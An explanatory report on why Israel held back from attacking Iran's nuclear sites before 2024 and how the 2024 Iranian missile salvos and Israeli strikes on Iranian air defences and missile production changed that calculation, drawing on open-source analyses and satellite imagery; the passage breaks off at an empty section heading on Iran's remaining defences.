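# How the 2024 Israel–Iran exchanges and the weakening of Hezbollah opened a window for strikes on Iran

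## What held Israel back from attacking Iran's nuclear sites before 2024?

Iran and Israel have been enemies since 1979, when a revolution overthrew Iran's monarchy, which was on good terms with Israel, and established an Islamic republic whose leaders have repeatedly called for Israel's destruction. For four decades the two countries fought mostly indirectly. Iran armed groups around Israel, above all Hezbollah, a Shiite militia and political party in Lebanon. Israel fought those groups and, by most accounts, secretly sabotaged Iranian nuclear work and killed Iranian scientists. In 2024 the two states fired on each other openly for the first time, and in June 2025 Israel bombed the nuclear sites it had been threatening to attack since at least 2012.

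### The programme and the threats

The dispute is about uranium enrichment, in which centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium enriched up to about 5% can fuel power reactors, and at around 90% it can be used in a bomb. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a country with a civilian enrichment plant is much of the way to a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel*, a September 2012 briefing for the US Congress, Iran had by then produced enough low-enriched uranium for four weapons if it were enriched further. Iran's leaders said the programme was only for energy and research. American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was keeping open the option of building a weapon but had not decided to do so.

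Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of an Iranian threat to annihilate Israel. His defence minister, Ehud Barak, mostly avoided the word "existential", arguing that Israel was strong enough to protect itself. But even Israelis who shared Barak's confidence tended to call the risk unacceptable, because an Iran that had a bomb, or could assemble one quickly, might back Hezbollah and other armed groups with less fear of retaliation.

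Israel's threats to attack grew louder in 2011 and 2012. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) recounts that Netanyahu and Barak repeatedly indicated that Israel might soon have to act alone, before Iran's facilities could withstand an Israeli attack. On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu asked the UN General Assembly for a "clear red line", according to the United Nations' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action* (2012). He wanted other states to act by the following summer, before Iran completed the middle stage of enrichment. He did not threaten that Israel would attack alone, and he argued that red lines prevent wars, as DW's *Israel draws Iranian red line* (2012) reported.

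Israel did not openly attack Iran's nuclear sites in the summer of 2013. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump took the United States out of that deal in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, well beyond the middle stage of enrichment, but Israel still did not openly attack the sites.

### Resolve and price

Netanyahu was considering a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. Such a strike gives the attacker much more freedom to choose the moment than responding to an attack already under way. Israel had carried out two, against the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Each targeted a single site that was closer to Israel than Iran's nuclear sites are.

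Resolve is the amount of harm a state is willing to accept to get what it wants. The harm it actually faces depends on enemy rockets, lost aircraft and angry allies. A government attacks when its resolve exceeds that harm, with some allowance for the chance that the strikes fail. Restraint is therefore hard for outsiders to interpret, since a government that holds back may have been bluffing, or may care enormously about stopping a bomb but face ruinous harm if it attacks.

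Credibility is how far the target of a threat believes it will be carried out, so a state can have plenty of resolve but little credibility. In 2012 some commentators noted that Israel had given no warning before its attacks of 1981 and 2007, and concluded that the talk of attacking Iran was posturing. One journalist, cited by the Congressional Research Service, suggested that Israel might strike just to show a sceptical world that it was serious.

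A window of vulnerability is a limited period in which attacking a rival is easier or more effective than it was before or will be later. Long before 2024, Israeli leaders were describing such a window and warning that it was closing. Barak told CNN in November 2011 that within nine months Iran might enter a "zone of immunity" by spreading its programme over so many sites that an attack would no longer achieve much. In recordings that Israeli television later broadcast and Jewish Journal summarised, he said that he and Netanyahu had both hoped to strike before Iran protected the sites more heavily. Netanyahu said in his UN speech that the enrichment plants would remain a credible target only until the middle of 2013, as Naharnet's *Netanyahu 'Red Line' Demand Hardens Iran Nuclear Showdown* reported.

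These deadlines are questionable. American military planners reportedly doubted that the zone of immunity was so near. Israeli officials had given a similarly vague warning towards the end of George W. Bush's presidency, when they spoke of a "point of no return". Some observers thought that such dates served mainly to frighten Iran and hurry Washington.

### Retaliation

Hezbollah was the main reason Israel had not attacked Iran's nuclear sites, according to Danny Citrinowicz, who used to oversee research on Iran in Israeli military intelligence. He said in Bloomberg's *Israel Has a New Operational Freedom After Crippling Hezbollah* (November 2024) that this "was always connected to concerns about Hezbollah". Chuck Freilich, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, told The Jerusalem Post that Iran had set up the organisation in 1982 precisely for this kind of scenario. Analysts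 at JISS, an Israeli think tank, described an Iranian strategy of surrounding Israel with "a circle of rocket fire" to deter it from acting against the nuclear programme.

Hezbollah was a serious threat because it was just across Israel's northern border, and its arsenal was eventually estimated at 150,000 rockets and missiles. Israelis expected that bombing Iran would start a war with Hezbollah, and that weeks of fire from Lebanon would overwhelm their air defences and black out their cities.

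Hezbollah's arsenal deterred Israel only while the group held it back. TRENDS Research & Advisory, another think tank, describes it as a latent threat, meant to discourage an attack on Iran rather than to be used. It was also uncertain whether Hezbollah would fire if Israel attacked. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2012 that the group had become a political force with its own interests in Lebanon, and that it might stay out to avoid a repeat of its 2006 war with Israel. However, an Israeli cabinet could hardly plan on Hezbollah staying out.

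Iran could also retaliate directly. Its hundreds of short-range missiles could not reach Israel, but its medium-range Shahab-3 could strike anywhere in the country. Estimates in 2012 gave Iran between 25 and a little over 100 Shahab-3s, none of them very accurate, and fewer than 50 launchers. Israel had interceptors against them but had never tested them in war, and most Israelis were not convinced by Barak's public forecast of about 500 casualties. At that scale, Iran's own missiles added to the risks of an attack but were not the main one. They became a larger part of the risk as Iran built more. JINSA's *Two Years Into the War*, an Israeli view of the conflict, treats the drive for many thousands of ballistic missiles as the second pillar of Iran's strategy, alongside the nuclear programme.

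### Distance, air defence and rock

Other obstacles made an attack less likely to succeed. Israeli censorship kept most operational details out of print, so the numbers come largely from open-source estimates that the Congressional Research Service collected.

Israeli aircraft would have had to cross some combination of Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Iraq, Syria and Turkey in both directions. The fighters might have slipped through undetected, but the large tankers needed to refuel them probably could not. Israel had nine tankers by one count, and a 2009 study estimated that a single mission against three sites would need the equivalent of twelve. The sites were the main enrichment plant at Natanz, the uranium conversion plant at Isfahan and the heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak. Hitting all three together would have required about 90 fighters, including all 25 of Israel's F-15Is, its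 most capable type, which left little margin for breakdowns. One American analyst thought Israel would get only one wave of strikes, but many military analysts believed that reaching every critical site would take hundreds of sorties over several weeks.

Iran's air defences were a lesser worry in 2012. Iran relied on Hawk missiles bought from the United States before the revolution, Soviet-designed SA-2s of the Vietnam era and a few somewhat newer SA-5s, though some analysts believed it had a modern network to coordinate them. Analysts expected Israel to lose significantly more aircraft if Iran acquired the S-300, a Russian-made long-range surface-to-air missile system. Russia later supplied it, and it became the most advanced part of Iran's air defences, so in this respect an attack grew harder during the years when Israel was holding back.

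Another obstacle was Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, under an estimated 295 feet of rock. The GBU-28, the heaviest bunker-buster the United States was known to have sold Israel, could go through about 100 feet of earth. One or two of these bombs would probably have broken the reinforced roof at Natanz, but at Fordow they could have damaged the entrances and not the hall where the centrifuges stood. A strike might still have stopped the plant without destroying it, by shaking the delicate centrifuges or wrecking tunnels, air shafts and power lines, but nobody outside Iran could say how well the machines were cushioned against shock.

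Estimates of how long an Israeli attack might delay Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a year at most, according to one senior Israeli official, to five years. An unnamed Israeli decision-maker, widely assumed to be Barak, told the newspaper Ha'aretz in August 2012 that "the objective is delay": if Israel could hold the programme up for six to ten years, the regime might fall first. Meir Dagan, who had run the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, until early 2011, said that bombing would instead unite Iranians behind their leaders and give the regime a justification for rebuilding.

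### Washington

American opposition made an attack riskier for Israel and less likely to succeed. Israel relied on American fighters and bombs, and on American help against Iranian missiles. American officials feared that an Israeli attack could start a regional war. Leon Panetta, the secretary of defence, warned in December 2011 that Iran would blame the United States and might strike its ships and bases. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in August 2012 that he did not want to be "complicit" if Israel attacked. President Barack Obama promised to prevent an Iranian bomb, but his administration rejected Israel's request for firm deadlines.

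Israel and the United States disagreed partly because their military capabilities were unequal. Israel had lighter bombs and fewer tanker aircraft, so it would lose the ability to do serious damage long before the United States did. Washington could therefore wait with little risk, but waiting would leave Israel dependent on an American decision. A former Israeli official recalled Barak explaining that if Israel missed its last opportunity, it would have to rely on the Americans alone, and if they then chose not to attack, it would face an Iran with a bomb.

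The Israeli public also cared about American backing. In a March 2012 poll, 51% opposed an attack without American cooperation and 42% supported it, while 69% favoured an attack with American cooperation. American opposition was never strictly a veto. Netanyahu liked to recall that Israel had bombed Osirak without asking, and after he met Obama that month his spokesman said that Israel had received neither a red light nor a green one. The obstacle remained after 2024. Ynet's *'Sheer madness'* relays a Financial Times report that Trump stopped an Israeli attack on Iranian infrastructure planned for 10 October 2026.

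### The plans that Israel dropped

Barak has said that a different obstacle stopped him and Netanyahu from attacking Iran in each year from 2010 to 2012. In 2010 Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, told them that the armed forces were not ready. In 2011 his successor, Benny Gantz, said that the capability now existed, but two hawkish ministers, Moshe Yaalon and Yuval Steinitz, objected that Israel's losses could be too great, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). In 2012 the plan conflicted with a joint exercise with American forces, and Israel did not want to implicate its ally.

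This is one man's version, told to his biographers, and it flatters him as the one who was willing. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with Citrinowicz's "always", which he said in November 2024, when Israel had just crippled Hezbollah and the contrast with earlier years was fresh. Hezbollah was surely part of what Yaalon and Steinitz feared, since reports at the time had Yaalon worried about a backlash from Iran and its allies. But that fear does not explain why the air force was unready or why an exercise got in the way. The obstacles also changed over time. While the nuclear deal held, from 2015 to 2018, Israel had less need to attack, whatever the consequences. Later, when the deal's limits were gone and enrichment was rising, Israel faced a larger Hezbollah arsenal and better Iranian air defence than in 2012.

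### Events from April 2024 to February 2026

- **13–14 April 2024:** Iran fires drones and missiles at Israel from its own soil, after an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus.
- **27 September 2024:** Israel kills Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in Beirut.
- **1 October 2024:** Iran fires ballistic missiles at Israel.
- **26 October 2024:** Israel sends more than 100 warplanes against Iran and hits its air defences (the 26 October strike).
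- **8 December 2024:** Bashar al-Assad, Iran's ally in Syria, falls from power.
- **13–24 June 2025:** Israel attacks Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joins in on 22 June (the June 2025 war).
- **28 February 2026:** Israel and the United States attack Iran together (the start of the 2026 war).

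## How much harm did Iran's missiles do to Israel in 2024?

Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and about 180 ballistic missiles in October. The two attacks together caused one reported death, a Palestinian in the West Bank. Before these attacks, Israelis had only forecasts of the harm Iranian retaliation would do, such as Barak's figure of about 500 casualties. The actual harm was far smaller, but many more missiles landed in October than in April, and analysts disagreed about what would happen in a longer war.

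### The attack of 13–14 April

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that operates Iran's missiles. CBS News' *What Iran launched at Israel in its unprecedented attack* (2024) reported seven officers killed, including two generals, while The Iran Primer's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel* counted three generals. Israel had already killed several senior Guards officers since 7 October 2023, when Hamas, a Palestinian group allied with Iran, attacked Israel. This time Iran responded from its own territory. Grajewski (2024) writes in *Iran Has Shown Its Vulnerabilities* that Iran wanted to establish a rule that it would retaliate militarily when Israel attacked its interests.

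American officials thought the main target was Nevatim, an air base in Israel's southern desert that houses its F-35 stealth fighters, because an F-35 had probably bombed the consulate. Rubin (2024), in *Operation True Promise*, describes a wider aim of crippling two air bases and possibly an intelligence site on Mount Hermon. Iran used slow drones, faster cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, which arc above the atmosphere and come down at great speed. Krzyzaniak (2024), in *Iran's Missile Attack Against Israel*, inferred from the weapons' speeds that Iran had probably staggered the launches so that everything would arrive at about the same time and swamp the defences. Allied groups in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Lebanon also fired.

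The table below lists the Israeli military's count of the weapons and Krzyzaniak's flight times. The interception figures come from CBS News, The Jerusalem Post and the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Iran's Attacks* (2024).

| Weapon | Number fired | Flight time from Iran | Main interceptions | Reached Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 170 | 7 hours or more | More than 70 by American aircraft, dozens by Israeli jets | None |
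| Cruise missiles | More than 30 | At least 1.5 hours | 25 by Israel | None |
| Ballistic missiles | About 120 | Under 15 minutes | Mostly by Israel's Arrow 2 and Arrow 3 interceptors | 5 to 9 |

Israel said that it and its partners had stopped 99% of the weapons (Federman and Gambrell, 2024, *Israel says Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles*), and American officials repeated the number. It was slightly too high, because 1% of about 320 weapons is about three, and more ballistic missiles than that landed. American officials told CBS News that five did, while Krzyzaniak put the number at about nine.

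The 99% figure also overstates how well Israel coped with the ballistic missiles, because it includes drones and cruise missiles, which made up well over half of the total and never reached Israel. Between 4% and 8% of the ballistic missiles landed in Israel. One American official told CBS News that roughly half had failed at launch or crashed on the way. If so, the defenders faced only about 60 and let through between 8% and 15% of them. At that rate, 10 to 18 would have landed if every missile had worked.

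The damage was slight. Daniel Hagari, the Israeli military's spokesman, said that at the Nevatim base one missile landed near the runway, two fell in open areas and one hit beside a building under construction. Al Majalla's *Lessons learned from Iran's drone barrage into Israel* also reports that a C-130 transport plane was damaged and that four missiles fell harmlessly on a second base, Ramon. Shrapnel severely injured a seven-year-old girl from a Bedouin village, the only known casualty.

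### Did Iran mean the April attack to fail?

Reports circulated that Iran had given neighbouring countries 72 hours' notice of its April attack. If it had, the attack would be weak evidence of what Iranian missiles could do, since Iran might have arranged for Israel to stop them. A senior American official told reporters the next day that the report was "absolutely not true" and that Iran had intended to destroy and kill, but he had an interest in presenting the result as the defeat of an all-out attack. A reporter on the call pointed out that Iran had in any case publicly signalled its reply for more than a week.

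The attack was too large to dismiss easily as a show. More than 100 ballistic missiles were in the air at once, which the official placed at the high end of what Washington had expected. He recalled that nobody in the White House knew until the attack was over whether the defences would hold. But Iran also limited the attack, and while it was still under way, sent the Americans a message through Swiss diplomats suggesting that it would stop there. Iran most likely wanted to do real damage to military bases and then end the exchange.

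### What the allies contributed

The United States had about ten days to prepare for the attack. President Joe Biden sent an additional destroyer, American and Israeli officers worked out who would shoot at what, and General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region, went to Israel. British and French forces took part in the defense. Jordan opened its airspace to American and Israeli planes and shot down several projectiles itself. According to The Iran Primer, Hagari said such a coalition had never before worked together against Iran.

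Rubin credits the success substantially to the Americans. They certainly destroyed a large share of the drones. CENTCOM's *Defense of Israel Activities Update* (2024) claimed that American forces destroyed more than 80, including seven on the ground in Yemen. They stopped far fewer of the ballistic missiles. Two American destroyers in the Mediterranean shot down between four and six, and an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down one. A senior American officer said that Israeli systems made "the overwhelming majority" of the ballistic missile interceptions. Israel could therefore have stopped most of the ballistic missiles without its allies, though its air force would then have had many more drones to chase.

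The political side of American help mattered at least as much to Israel. Washington said it had taken no part in the Damascus strike, but it defended Israel against the consequences, and the official said afterwards that it would do so again. An Israeli government considering a larger attack on Iran could infer that the United States would help defend Israel even after an Israeli strike it had not approved. The inference had limits, since killing officers in Syria is a much smaller step than bombing nuclear sites in Iran. The United States also ruled out joining any Israeli counter-attack, and Biden told Netanyahu that Israel had come out far ahead. Israel replied with a small strike on 19 April.

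### The attack of 1 October

Iran's new rule did not stop Israel from killing Ismail Haniyeh, the leader of Hamas, in Tehran in July. On 27 September Israel killed Nasrallah in Beirut, along with Abbas Nilforoushan, a general in the Guards. *Iran's Second Missile Attack on Israel* (Krzyzaniak, 2024) reports that the Guards gave all three deaths as their reason for firing about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October. Iran used no drones or cruise missiles, gave little or no warning, and finished the attack in less than 45 minutes.

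Iran aimed at three air bases, Nevatim, Tel Nof and Hatzerim, and at the Mossad headquarters on the northern edge of Tel Aviv. Falling debris killed a Palestinian man near Jericho, and shrapnel lightly injured two Israelis in Tel Aviv. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, October 1, 2024* (2024) listed a school near Tel Nof among the places hit.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that afternoon that the attack "appears to have been defeated and ineffective", but stressed that he was relying on early reports (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pentagon said Israel had intercepted most of the missiles. Israel acknowledged that missiles hit several air bases but said they damaged no aircraft and did not affect its operations.

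The satellite company Planet photographed Nevatim the next day. *Satellite images show dozens of Iranian missiles struck near Israeli air base* (Brumfiel, 2024) reports that researchers led by Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies counted about 32 missile impact points. In *IMINT* (Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, 2024), Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the US-based Center for Naval Analyses, counted at least 33 and thought the total might be closer to 40 because cloud covered part of the base. He had examined the images with Lewis's team, so the two counts are not independent. Even so, anyone could buy the images and check the craters, which was not true of the official claims.

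Lewis said that if Nevatim was representative, more than half of Iran's missiles had got through. But it may well have been unrepresentative. Eveleth saw only two impacts around the Mossad headquarters, the nearer about 520 metres from the building, and he had no images yet of Tel Nof. At least 18% of the missiles got through, since 32 of the 180 that Iran fired landed on Nevatim alone. That is at least double the share that landed anywhere in Israel in April, though it is still compatible with Israel's claim to have intercepted most of the salvo. Binnie (2024), in *IRGC improves performance for second long-range attack on Israel*, observed that Israeli and American officials had effectively conceded a much lower interception rate than in April.

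More than 30 missile impacts at Nevatim airbase did surprisingly little damage. They wrecked a hangar for refuelling aircraft, destroyed part of a support building and probably seriously damaged a third building. Most of the others hit empty ground or taxiways, and Israel had largely repaired the taxiways within days. In *Clearer Picture Of Damage To Israeli Airbase From Iranian Ballistic Missiles Emerges*, Newdick and Rogoway (2024) found no support in the images for Iranian reports that 20 F-35s had been destroyed. They think most of the F-35s were in the air when the missiles arrived, though some must have been on the ground for maintenance. Two missiles landed on either side of a row of F-35 shelters, and another may have hit a shelter directly and failed to explode. Eveleth attributed the limited damage as much to luck as to the missiles' inaccuracy.

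### Why more missiles got through the second time

Iran changed several things between April and October, so it is hard to say which mattered most. It fired 50% more ballistic missiles in October, and a larger share of them were newer solid-fuel types, the Kheibar Shekan and reportedly the Fattah-1, whose warheads can manoeuvre as they descend. If the American official was right that half of April's missiles failed, the many craters the researchers found in October suggest that solid fuel also improved reliability. Binnie thought it unclear whether the number or the type of missiles had made the main difference.

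Leaving out the drones probably also helped Iran. In April they were meant to exhaust the defences, but they took hours to arrive, which gave warning of the attack. Grajewski thinks Iran used only ballistic missiles in October to avoid early detection. Israel's allies had also prepared less for the October attack. Two American destroyers, the USS Cole and the USS Bulkeley, fired about a dozen interceptors, according to the Pentagon's account, published by the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. If each had hit a different missile, they would have stopped about one in fifteen.

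Another possible explanation, according to Lewis, is that Israel chose not to defend Nevatim. Brumfiel quotes him as saying, "It did not look like they were trying to defend this base." Iron Dome, Israel's best-known system, works only against short-range weapons like those Hamas and Hezbollah fire. Missiles from Iran require Arrow interceptors, which are expensive, and Israel may not have had many. It may have saved them for Tel Aviv and accepted craters in the desert.

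Eveleth found it plausible that Israel was conserving interceptors, that the number of missiles had overwhelmed it, or both. He rejected the idea that Israel ignored only the missiles it knew would miss. Many of those that missed landed within metres of something valuable, and he doubted that anyone could predict a manoeuvring warhead's landing point that precisely in mid-flight. So if Israel let the missiles through, it risked losing hangars and aircraft.

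To judge how much harm a war would do to Israel, it matters whether Arrow interceptors missed their targets or Israel chose to hold them back. If they missed, Israel had a technical problem that might grow with each new Iranian missile. If Israel held them back, the important number is how many interceptors it had left, which Israel does not publish.

### Reassurance and warning

Kasapoglu, in *Israel-Iran War Enters New Stage*, saw no evidence that the October attack had put a base out of action or even severely damaged one, and noted that Israel keeps its combat aircraft in hardened structures. Krzyzaniak similarly concluded that the missiles that got through in October were too inaccurate, or carried too small a warhead, to destroy particular high-value targets. April's failure might have been due to advance notice and older weapons, but neither applied in October. Israel had now come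 through two large salvos with its air force intact. This was new and valuable information for Israel, because Iran's leaders had long relied on these missiles to deter an attack on their country.

The attacks did make Iran's threats to retaliate directly more credible, since it had fired on Israel from its own soil twice in six months. Iran had also landed dozens of warheads on one of Israel's best-protected bases. After October, Israel had little doubt that Iran would fire back, but it also had much better grounds for thinking it could withstand the damage. Grajewski concluded that Iran's attempt to deter Israel in this way had largely backfired.

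Other analysts thought the small amount of damage was a misleading guide to how dangerous the missiles were. Inaccurate missiles do little to an air base, which is mostly empty ground, but a miss in a city still hits something. Newdick and Rogoway warned that the same missiles could have killed very many people if Iran had aimed them at civilian areas. American officials were already describing the October attack as aimed at such areas. In the White House's *Background Press Call on Israel's Targeted Strikes Against Military Targets in Iran* (2024), one of them said that many of the missiles had targeted Tel Aviv. That is hard to reconcile with the Guards' list of bases and the locations of most of the known impacts, although the Mossad headquarters is on the city's edge.

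Both attacks were also short, and together they used about 300 ballistic missiles. Pentagon officials had put Iran's arsenal at over 3,000, though that total presumably included types that cannot reach Israel. Krzyzaniak inferred from the nearly simultaneous launches in April that Iran might have more than 100 launchers for medium-range missiles, compared with estimates of fewer than 50 in 2012. Iran was responding to the deaths of officers and allies, so neither attack showed how much it would fire, or for how long, if Israel bombed its nuclear sites.

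In a longer war, the stock of interceptors would matter more than the accuracy of the missiles. Eveleth pointed out that an interceptor costs more than a ballistic missile and that Iran was expanding all three of its missile production sites. He expected that Iran could build missiles faster than Israel could build interceptors and, in a long war, would keep firing until Israel ran out. The United States eased the problem later in October by sending a THAAD battery, which shoots down ballistic missiles. But the battery came with a limited supply of interceptors and made Israel more dependent on the United States.

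The two readings are compatible. If Iran's missiles had done little harm so far but Iran was building them faster than Israel could build interceptors, Israel would suffer less by attacking Iran soon than by attacking later. Krzyzaniak also raised a possibility that would have worried Israeli planners. After watching their conventional missiles fail to deter Israel, Iranian leaders might become more interested in nuclear warheads, because these need much less accuracy and only one has to get through.

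## How much of Iran's air defence did Israel destroy in 2024?

An Israeli government planning to attack Iran had to expect to lose aircraft and crews, especially after Russia delivered the S-300 in 2016. Israel attacked Iran's air defences twice in 2024, on 19 April and 26 October. By the end of the year, probably none of Iran's four S-300 systems could work as designed, but how many of them Israel had destroyed is much less certain. Iran still had plenty of other air defence weapons.

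### Why one radar matters so much

A layered air defence combines radars, command centres and missile batteries. Early-warning radars detect approaching aircraft from hundreds of kilometres away, but they are usually too imprecise to guide a missile. Their operators report to a command centre, which assigns the target to a missile battery. The battery's own fire-control radar, also called an engagement radar, then tracks the aircraft precisely enough for a missile to reach it. The launchers only carry and fire the missiles. Commanders place long-range and short-range batteries so that an aircraft that gets past one comes within reach of another.

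An attacker can disable a battery by destroying only its engagement radar. Without that radar, the battery can neither track nor engage a target, as Ganzeveld explains in *The Consequences of the IDF Strikes into Iran*. Losing an early-warning radar or a command link does less harm, but it leaves the crews less time to react.

Arms Control Wonk's *Iran's (Not So) Integrated Air Defenses at Natanz* describes the layers of air defence around Iran's main enrichment plant. Two early-warning radars, derived from a Soviet design, had a range of about 200 km. South of the plant was a Khordad-15, an Iranian-built battery whose radar could track aircraft at about 120 km, and just to the west was a Tor, a Russian-made missile system. An S-300 near Isfahan had a longer reach, up to 200 km, according to ABC News' *Satellite photos suggest Iran air defense radar struck in Isfahan*. Iran could not easily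 replace the S-300. It agreed to buy the system from Russia in 2007, but Moscow suspended the sale in 2010 after objections from the United States and Israel, and delivered only after the 2015 nuclear deal.

### The strike near Isfahan

On 19 April, Israeli aircraft outside Iran fired at least three missiles at an air base in Isfahan in response to Iran's first missile attack, according to media reports collected in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2024). Missile debris in Iraq and a suspected Israeli strike on a Syrian radar station the same day suggest that the jets crossed Syria and fired from over Iraq. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, denied that any strike had taken place and compared the weapons to children's toys.

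Satellite photographs contradicted him, showing burn marks around where the S-300's engagement radar had stood. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tried to cover up damage of alleged Israeli strikes* reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought the vehicle carrying the radar had probably caught fire. A day later another vehicle stood in its place. Chris Biggers, a former US government imagery analyst, identified it as a radar that could not perform the same function as the destroyed one, and called the swap "a case of denial and deception".

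Accounts differ on where the launchers were. Biggers said Iran had removed the battery's other components before the attack, while the Institute for Science and International Security described four launchers at the site. On either account the launchers probably survived. Iran therefore had an expensive battery that could not aim, but it might repair the battery if it found another suitable radar.

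The strike was tiny, but it showed both governments that an S-300, which can shoot down missiles as well as aircraft, had failed to protect its own radar. An unnamed American official quoted by Crisis Group said that Israel wanted to signal this capability without escalating, and that the radar site helped protect Natanz. But hitting one radar fell far short of suppressing the air defences of a country as large as Iran.

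### The strike of 26 October

Israel replied to Iran's second missile attack by sending about 100 aircraft to attack around 20 sites in three waves. *Operation Days of Repentance*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, puts Israel's whole combat fleet at 270 to 300 aircraft. RUSI thought the attacking aircraft had probably flown through Syria and launched their weapons over Iraq, which later complained to the United Nations. The Hudson Institute's *Assessing the Political and Military Scope of Israel's Strikes on Iran* says Israel first destroyed air defences in Syria to clear the way, but could not confirm reports of similar strikes in Iraq.

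The aircraft appear to have used air-launched ballistic missiles. A fighter releases these from high altitude, and a rocket motor carries them towards targets that may be hundreds of kilometres away. This allowed Israel's older, non-stealthy jets to stay out of range of Iranian batteries. Admiral Tony Radakin, the head of the British armed forces, said that the aircraft carried fewer than 100 munitions and that no aircraft in the first wave came within 100 miles of its target, as Iran International's *UK Defense Chief* (2024) reports. An Iranian officer claimed that Israel had fired more than 600 missiles. The War Zone's *Israeli Strikes Knocked Out All Of Iran's S-300 Air Defense Systems* calls that figure vastly inflated, since it would mean about six missiles per aircraft.

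The October strike showed that Israel could hit fixed sites deep inside Iran from a distance. Outsiders could not establish whether any Israeli aircraft entered Iranian airspace that night, although at least one journalist heard in a briefing that some did. A campaign against the nuclear programme would need far more than 100 bombs, many of them released close to the target, so Israeli crews would have to fly over Iran night after night. The October strike made those flights less dangerous but did not test whether Israel could carry them out repeatedly.

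Many of the targets were air defences. The War Zone reports that the Institute for the Study of War counted three or four S-300 sites among them, including one at Tehran's international airport. Israel also hit the defences around the Abadan oil refinery, a gas field, and a petrochemical complex and port in the south-west. It damaged two Ghadir early-warning radars in south-western Iran. The Hudson Institute describes these as derivatives of a Russian radar meant to detect stealth aircraft. Iran had built them largely to detect Israel's F-35s.

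Israel did not strike the refinery, the other energy plants or Iran's working nuclear sites, because the Biden administration wanted them spared. RUSI called this a win for American leverage, which Washington had gained by sending the THAAD missile-defence battery. Israel did destroy one building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, that had belonged to the nuclear weapons programme American intelligence believes Iran stopped in 2003. Washington's limits did not protect the air defences around the spared sites, so Israel could keep to the limits and still make a later attack on those sites easier. To that extent, Israel itself created Iran's window of vulnerability, during a retaliation that Washington had accepted.

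### Damage to missile production

The strike also damaged Iran's ability to build the solid-fuel missiles that had performed best on 1 October. Israel attacked buildings at Parchin and Khojir, both near Tehran, where workers blend the missiles' propellant in large industrial mixers. Ganzeveld, citing the news site Axios, writes that Iran cannot make these mixers itself, buys them from China and would need at least a year to replace them.

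A third site was Shahroud, a Revolutionary Guards base about 370 km north-east of Tehran, which Iran never acknowledged as a target. The Associated Press's *Satellite photos show Israeli strike likely hit important Iran Revolutionary Guard missile* reports that the main building was a wrecked frame. Fabian Hinz, a missile expert at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, thought the building was probably used for mixing and casting propellant. Crates beside it were about the right size for the motors of the Kheibar Shekan and Fattah-1 missiles.

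Radakin said Iran could not produce ballistic missiles for a year. Hinz was more careful, saying the images proved an impact but nobody yet knew whether production had been "crippled" or "just damaged". His caution seems right, since a photograph of a collapsed roof cannot show which machines were underneath or whether Iran kept spares elsewhere.

The strikes left most of Iran's existing missiles intact, and Iran would fire about 500 of them at Israel in June 2025. But Israel gained time to build up its interceptors before Iran's stock of its best missiles could grow quickly again. If the estimate of a year was right, that stock would grow slowly, if at all, until about October 2025.

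### Did Israel destroy all four S-300s?

The claim that Israel destroyed Iran's last S-300 systems comes mainly from unnamed officials. American and Israeli officials told The Wall Street Journal that the October strike had destroyed the last three, and that Iran had shot down "few if any" of the incoming missiles. Fox News reported much the same from a senior American official. It also quoted Amos Hochstein, a Biden adviser, as saying on an internal call that Iran was "essentially naked". These people had access to secret intelligence, but they also had a reason to stress Iran's weakness, because Israel and the United States were trying to dissuade Iran from firing again.

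Ganzeveld, who wrote for the Institute for the Study of War, says that the two Israeli strikes left all four systems inoperable, but that it is unclear how. Her number comes from the Fox News report, so it is not independent confirmation. "Inoperable" is also a weaker claim than "destroyed", since Israel could have disabled each battery by hitting one radar, as it had near Isfahan.

Satellite images partly support this account. Arms Control Wonk's *Whither the Iranian S-300?* reports that Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, looked for launchers at the old S-300 sites and found none before the June 2025 war. Iran may have towed away wreckage, or it may have hidden equipment that still worked. Lair told the Financial Times that there was "not much hard evidence" either way, according to The Week's *Bruised Iran back on the game* (2025).

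Later sightings suggest that Israel missed some of the launchers. Defence Security Asia's *Satellite Imagery Reveals Iran's S-300 Comeback Near Tehran* describes commercial images of S-300 launchers near the capital, and Defense Magazine's *Iran Fortifies Tehran Skies* (2026) dates redeployments there to mid-February 2026. Both outlets are trade publications of uncertain reliability, but Arms Control Wonk also reported that some launchers seemed to have reappeared. These reports are consistent with the view that the batteries were out of action between the strikes and the later sightings.

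Iran's own account deserves the least trust. Three days after the October strike, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told diplomats that it had caused "limited damage" and that Iran had acted immediately to restore the equipment. Other officials said they had "successfully countered" attacks on border radars. Iran had made similar claims in April, and satellite photographs soon disproved them. In February 2025 its commanders gave different accounts. The New Arab's *After Israeli strikes, how strong are Iran's air defences?* reports that the chief of staff, Mohammad Bagheri, called the damage minor and "completely repaired". On the same day Amir-Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' missile force, acknowledged that some defences were damaged but didn't say that Iran had fixed them.

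### What Iran still had by mid-2025

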